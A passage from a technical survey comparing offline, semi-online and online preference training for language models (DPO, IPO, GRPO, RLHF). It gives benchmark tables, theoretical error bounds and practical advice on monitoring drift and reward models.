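Newer results suggest that fresh responses matter more than the choice between DPO and a reinforcement-learning loss. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while varying s, the number of updates before the generating model receives the latest weights. Online training refreshes the generator after every update (s = 1), while offline DPO takes all its responses from the original model. A program checked the maths answers, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers to ordinary user requests. Every version used the same scorers, so the offline runs had a reward model but lacked fresh responses.

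The table gives accuracy on Math500 and scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, another test of general helpfulness, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Method | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
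| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | not reported | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain in maths and about a quarter of its gain on AlpacaEval 2. Semi-online DPO achieved nearly all of online DPO's gain in maths, even when the generator was up to 100 updates old (s = 100), but that setting was unstable on user requests. Neither online DPO nor GRPO was clearly better. GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, while online DPO scored higher with an older GPT-4 judge, by 60.1 to 55.0.

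These results seem to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that iterated DPO made the model worse at programming. The data may explain the difference. When the model produced no correct program, Xu and colleagues used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response, which left many preferred responses off-policy. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped maths problems for which the model's answers were all correct or all incorrect. They also updated the generator more often.

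Online training only on user requests with the reward model lowered Math500 accuracy from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent. Responses also grew longer because the reward model favoured length. In maths, the policy's next-token distribution became much narrower during online and semi-online training, and response lengths collapsed in some runs unless the reference model was updated along with the policy. The paper does not compare the methods at equal KL, so its results do not show which penalty worked better.

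### Comparisons from 2026

A reward model can help even without fresh responses. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) compares offline DPO with three-round iterative DPO on Anthropic-HH, using Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Iterative DPO won more often at both sizes. Although iterative DPO's separate preference model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and trained on the same pairs, it estimated preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did and was better at judging newly generated responses.

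This is compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding that classification accuracy did not predict win rate, because they measured how well the trained policy classified stored pairs, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured how well the labeller judged new ones. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) suggests that the labeller has an advantage because, on many tasks, judging an answer is simpler than producing one. Starting by learning a simple judge narrows the search to policies that are optimal for such a judge.

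Zhang and colleagues' method, DP3O, trains a preference model and uses its probabilities as soft labels for the stored pairs. If the model estimates that raters would choose one response over the other 80 per cent of the time, the DPO loss is lowest at βρ = log 4, or 1.39, whereas with a hard label the loss keeps falling as the margin widens. DP3O performed about as well as iterative DPO with 42 per cent less training time. Soft labels reduce overfitting to one-sided preferences, but they do not constrain response D in the four-response example.

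The value of fresh responses also depends on how many the developer can score. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) trained a model that predicts protein structures. With 100 scored samples, online and offline DPO performed about equally. With 1,000, online DPO reached a mean structural similarity of 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. The experiment used a single protein, so it is weak evidence for where the crossover would fall in language models.

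Not every comparison finds a gap between direct preference training and RLHF. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B averaged 6.33 over eight kinds of task before training, 6.45 after DPO, 6.36 after GRPO and 6.23 after PPO. These changes are too small to rank the methods usefully.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* concludes, mainly from Xu and colleagues' comparison, that reinforcement learning appears necessary to get the most from a language model. The results for online DPO support the narrower claim that the model needs to learn from its own recent responses.

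### What theory says about each side

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, asked how many pairs each method needs. In their setting, the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features, and the policy's log-probabilities are a weighted sum of d_P features, apart from normalisation. With n pairs, and leaving out constants and coverage factors, the true reward falls short of the best possible by at most about

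RLHF: β·KL(π_best‖π_ref) + √(d_R/n)

DPO: β·KL(π_best‖π_ref) + d_P/(βn).

The shared term is the reward lost by staying near the reference. The other term comes from limited data, and in DPO it grows as β shrinks. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs and both models have 100 features. At β = 0.1, the data term is 0.1 for both methods. At β = 0.01, it is still 0.1 for RLHF but rises to 1 for DPO, which is the entire range of the reward. With a million pairs and β = 0.1, the data term is smaller for DPO (0.001) than for RLHF (0.01).

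If β is set to √(d_P/n), DPO's data term becomes √(d_P/n), and the comparison with RLHF depends on whether the reward or the policy needs more features. RLHF does better when good responses are easier to recognise than to write, since the reward then needs fewer features. DPO has the advantage when the reward model cannot represent what raters want. More data cannot remove the error this causes in RLHF, whereas DPO's extra error shrinks with β, provided there are enough pairs to keep d_P/(βn) small.

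*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. RLHF does at least as well as DPO when only the policy model is too limited, and DPO can do better when only the reward model is too limited. If only k of d features affect the reward, RLHF can achieve an error of about k·log d/n from n samples, whereas DPO's error is at least of order d/n. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, these rates differ by a factor of about 14.

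*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) asks when minimising an offline loss gives a good policy. Its guarantee is stronger when the offline data cover the target policy better and when the loss has more curvature, meaning that it rises more sharply around its minimum. IPO's squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but DPO's logistic loss flattens as the margin widens, so a policy can be far from the target and still have almost the lowest loss.

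When a 770-million-parameter model was trained on the Reddit summaries, DPO's average margin reached 73 and its curvature fell to 0.0007 by the end of training. IPO ended with a margin of 4.7 and a curvature of 2. DPO's quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, while IPO's remained stable.

Dropping π_ref from the loss made the IPO policy slightly but consistently worse. For DPO, the effect was unclear because both versions collapsed. Yuan and colleagues point to a drawback of keeping π_ref, because even a reference that had already been through preference training favoured the rejected response in about 45 per cent of UltraFeedback pairs.

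Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee offers little assurance for long responses because it assumes that every log-probability lies between −R/4 and R/4. The 305-token response in the earlier example has a log-probability of −211, so R must be at least 844, and the logistic loss is essentially flat at margins of that size. The coverage assumption also excludes cases like response D, where a small error on the stored pairs gives no information about the error elsewhere.

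### Pairs from the model's own reference policy

Direct preference training is a reasonable first choice when the reference policy wrote both responses in each pair. *OffSeeker* (2026) used it to train agents for long research tasks, where live interaction during training would have been expensive. The fine-tuned model attempted each task several times, and the researchers paired the two best attempts with the two worst, which gave about 21,000 pairs.

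IPO or DPO with a moderate β and a single pass may need no correction. If a developer needs a small β or several passes, χPO is the best-supported option, because its guarantee assumes pairs sampled from π_ref and it tolerated small β and repeated passes better than DPO. Capped importance weights are also justified while the policy stays within a few nats of the reference, because π_ref is the right denominator. Forming pairs from the best and worst attempts, as in *OffSeeker*, changes the distribution of the pairs and makes the weights less exact.

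The developer should track quality and the reverse KL on fresh responses at each checkpoint, along with the average importance weight if the loss uses weights. A falling average weight or an early peak in quality means the training pairs no longer resemble what the policy generates. Generating new pairs with the current policy is then likely to help more than further passes over the old ones. Lanchantin and colleagues' offline runs were in this situation, and refreshing the responses recovered most of the gain they had been missing on user requests.

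### Pairs from other models and no sampling budget

The first correction is to fine-tune the reference model on good responses from the dataset before preference training, which brings it closer to the data. Xu and colleagues' safety results support this. Better pairs alone may not be enough, because Tang and colleagues' experiments show that training with a pairwise loss does not teach the policy to write like the stronger model that produced the pairs.

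For direct preference training, DPO is a safer base than IPO, for the reasons given earlier. WPO's weights are an option that takes little extra compute, but IS-DPO's weights are not justified. A developer who can train a preference model can use it to add soft labels without generating any text. Adding a small supervised loss on preferred responses, or rehearsing on reference data, protects the model against losing good answers.

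A developer who cannot sample responses for training still needs a few hundred fresh ones to measure quality and drift. The developer should also plot the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses separately.

If quality falls at every reasonable β, supervised fine-tuning alone may be the better choice, as it was for competition programming. Any budget for improvements should probably go to preference data first. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a comparison in which better preference data raised performance by 8 per cent, while replacing DPO with PPO raised it by 2.5 per cent. If drift persists with better data, collecting even one round of responses from the current policy would address the cause more directly than another reweighting scheme.

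### A budget for periodic sampling

Semi-online DPO is a good default for a developer who can periodically generate and score new responses. Refreshing the generator every 5 to 10 updates worked for user requests, and every 100 updates was enough for maths. Importance weights were unnecessary at these intervals. Between refreshes, the generator can produce responses in parallel without waiting for the trainer. If the KL still grows too quickly, the developer can add HyPO's penalty using the responses already generated for training, as long as they are recent.

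Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit from adding a supervised loss in their maths runs, where the preferred responses did not become much less likely. Adding this loss is mainly a correction for training on stored pairs.

A developer who chooses RLHF needs to monitor the reward model as closely as the policy. Human raters should regularly label a sample of the latest responses to check whether the reward model still agrees with the raters. Response length, next-token entropy and performance on tasks outside the training prompts can reveal failures that do not show up in the reward. If the reference model changes during training, the developer should also measure the KL from the original model, because the KL from the changing reference can stay small even when the policy has drifted far from the original.

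*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) reports steady gains from on-policy DPO but finds that some existing methods get worse with more rounds. When the reward model's agreement with raters falls, the developer should retrain it on new labels before continuing.

Switching to GRPO or PPO makes most sense when a program can check the answers, because the reward then stays accurate however far the policy moves. GRPO can also learn from every response in a group, whereas standard DPO uses only two. If the reward model judges new responses no better than DPO's implicit reward does, or the budget covers only a few hundred scores, training on stored pairs may work just as well.
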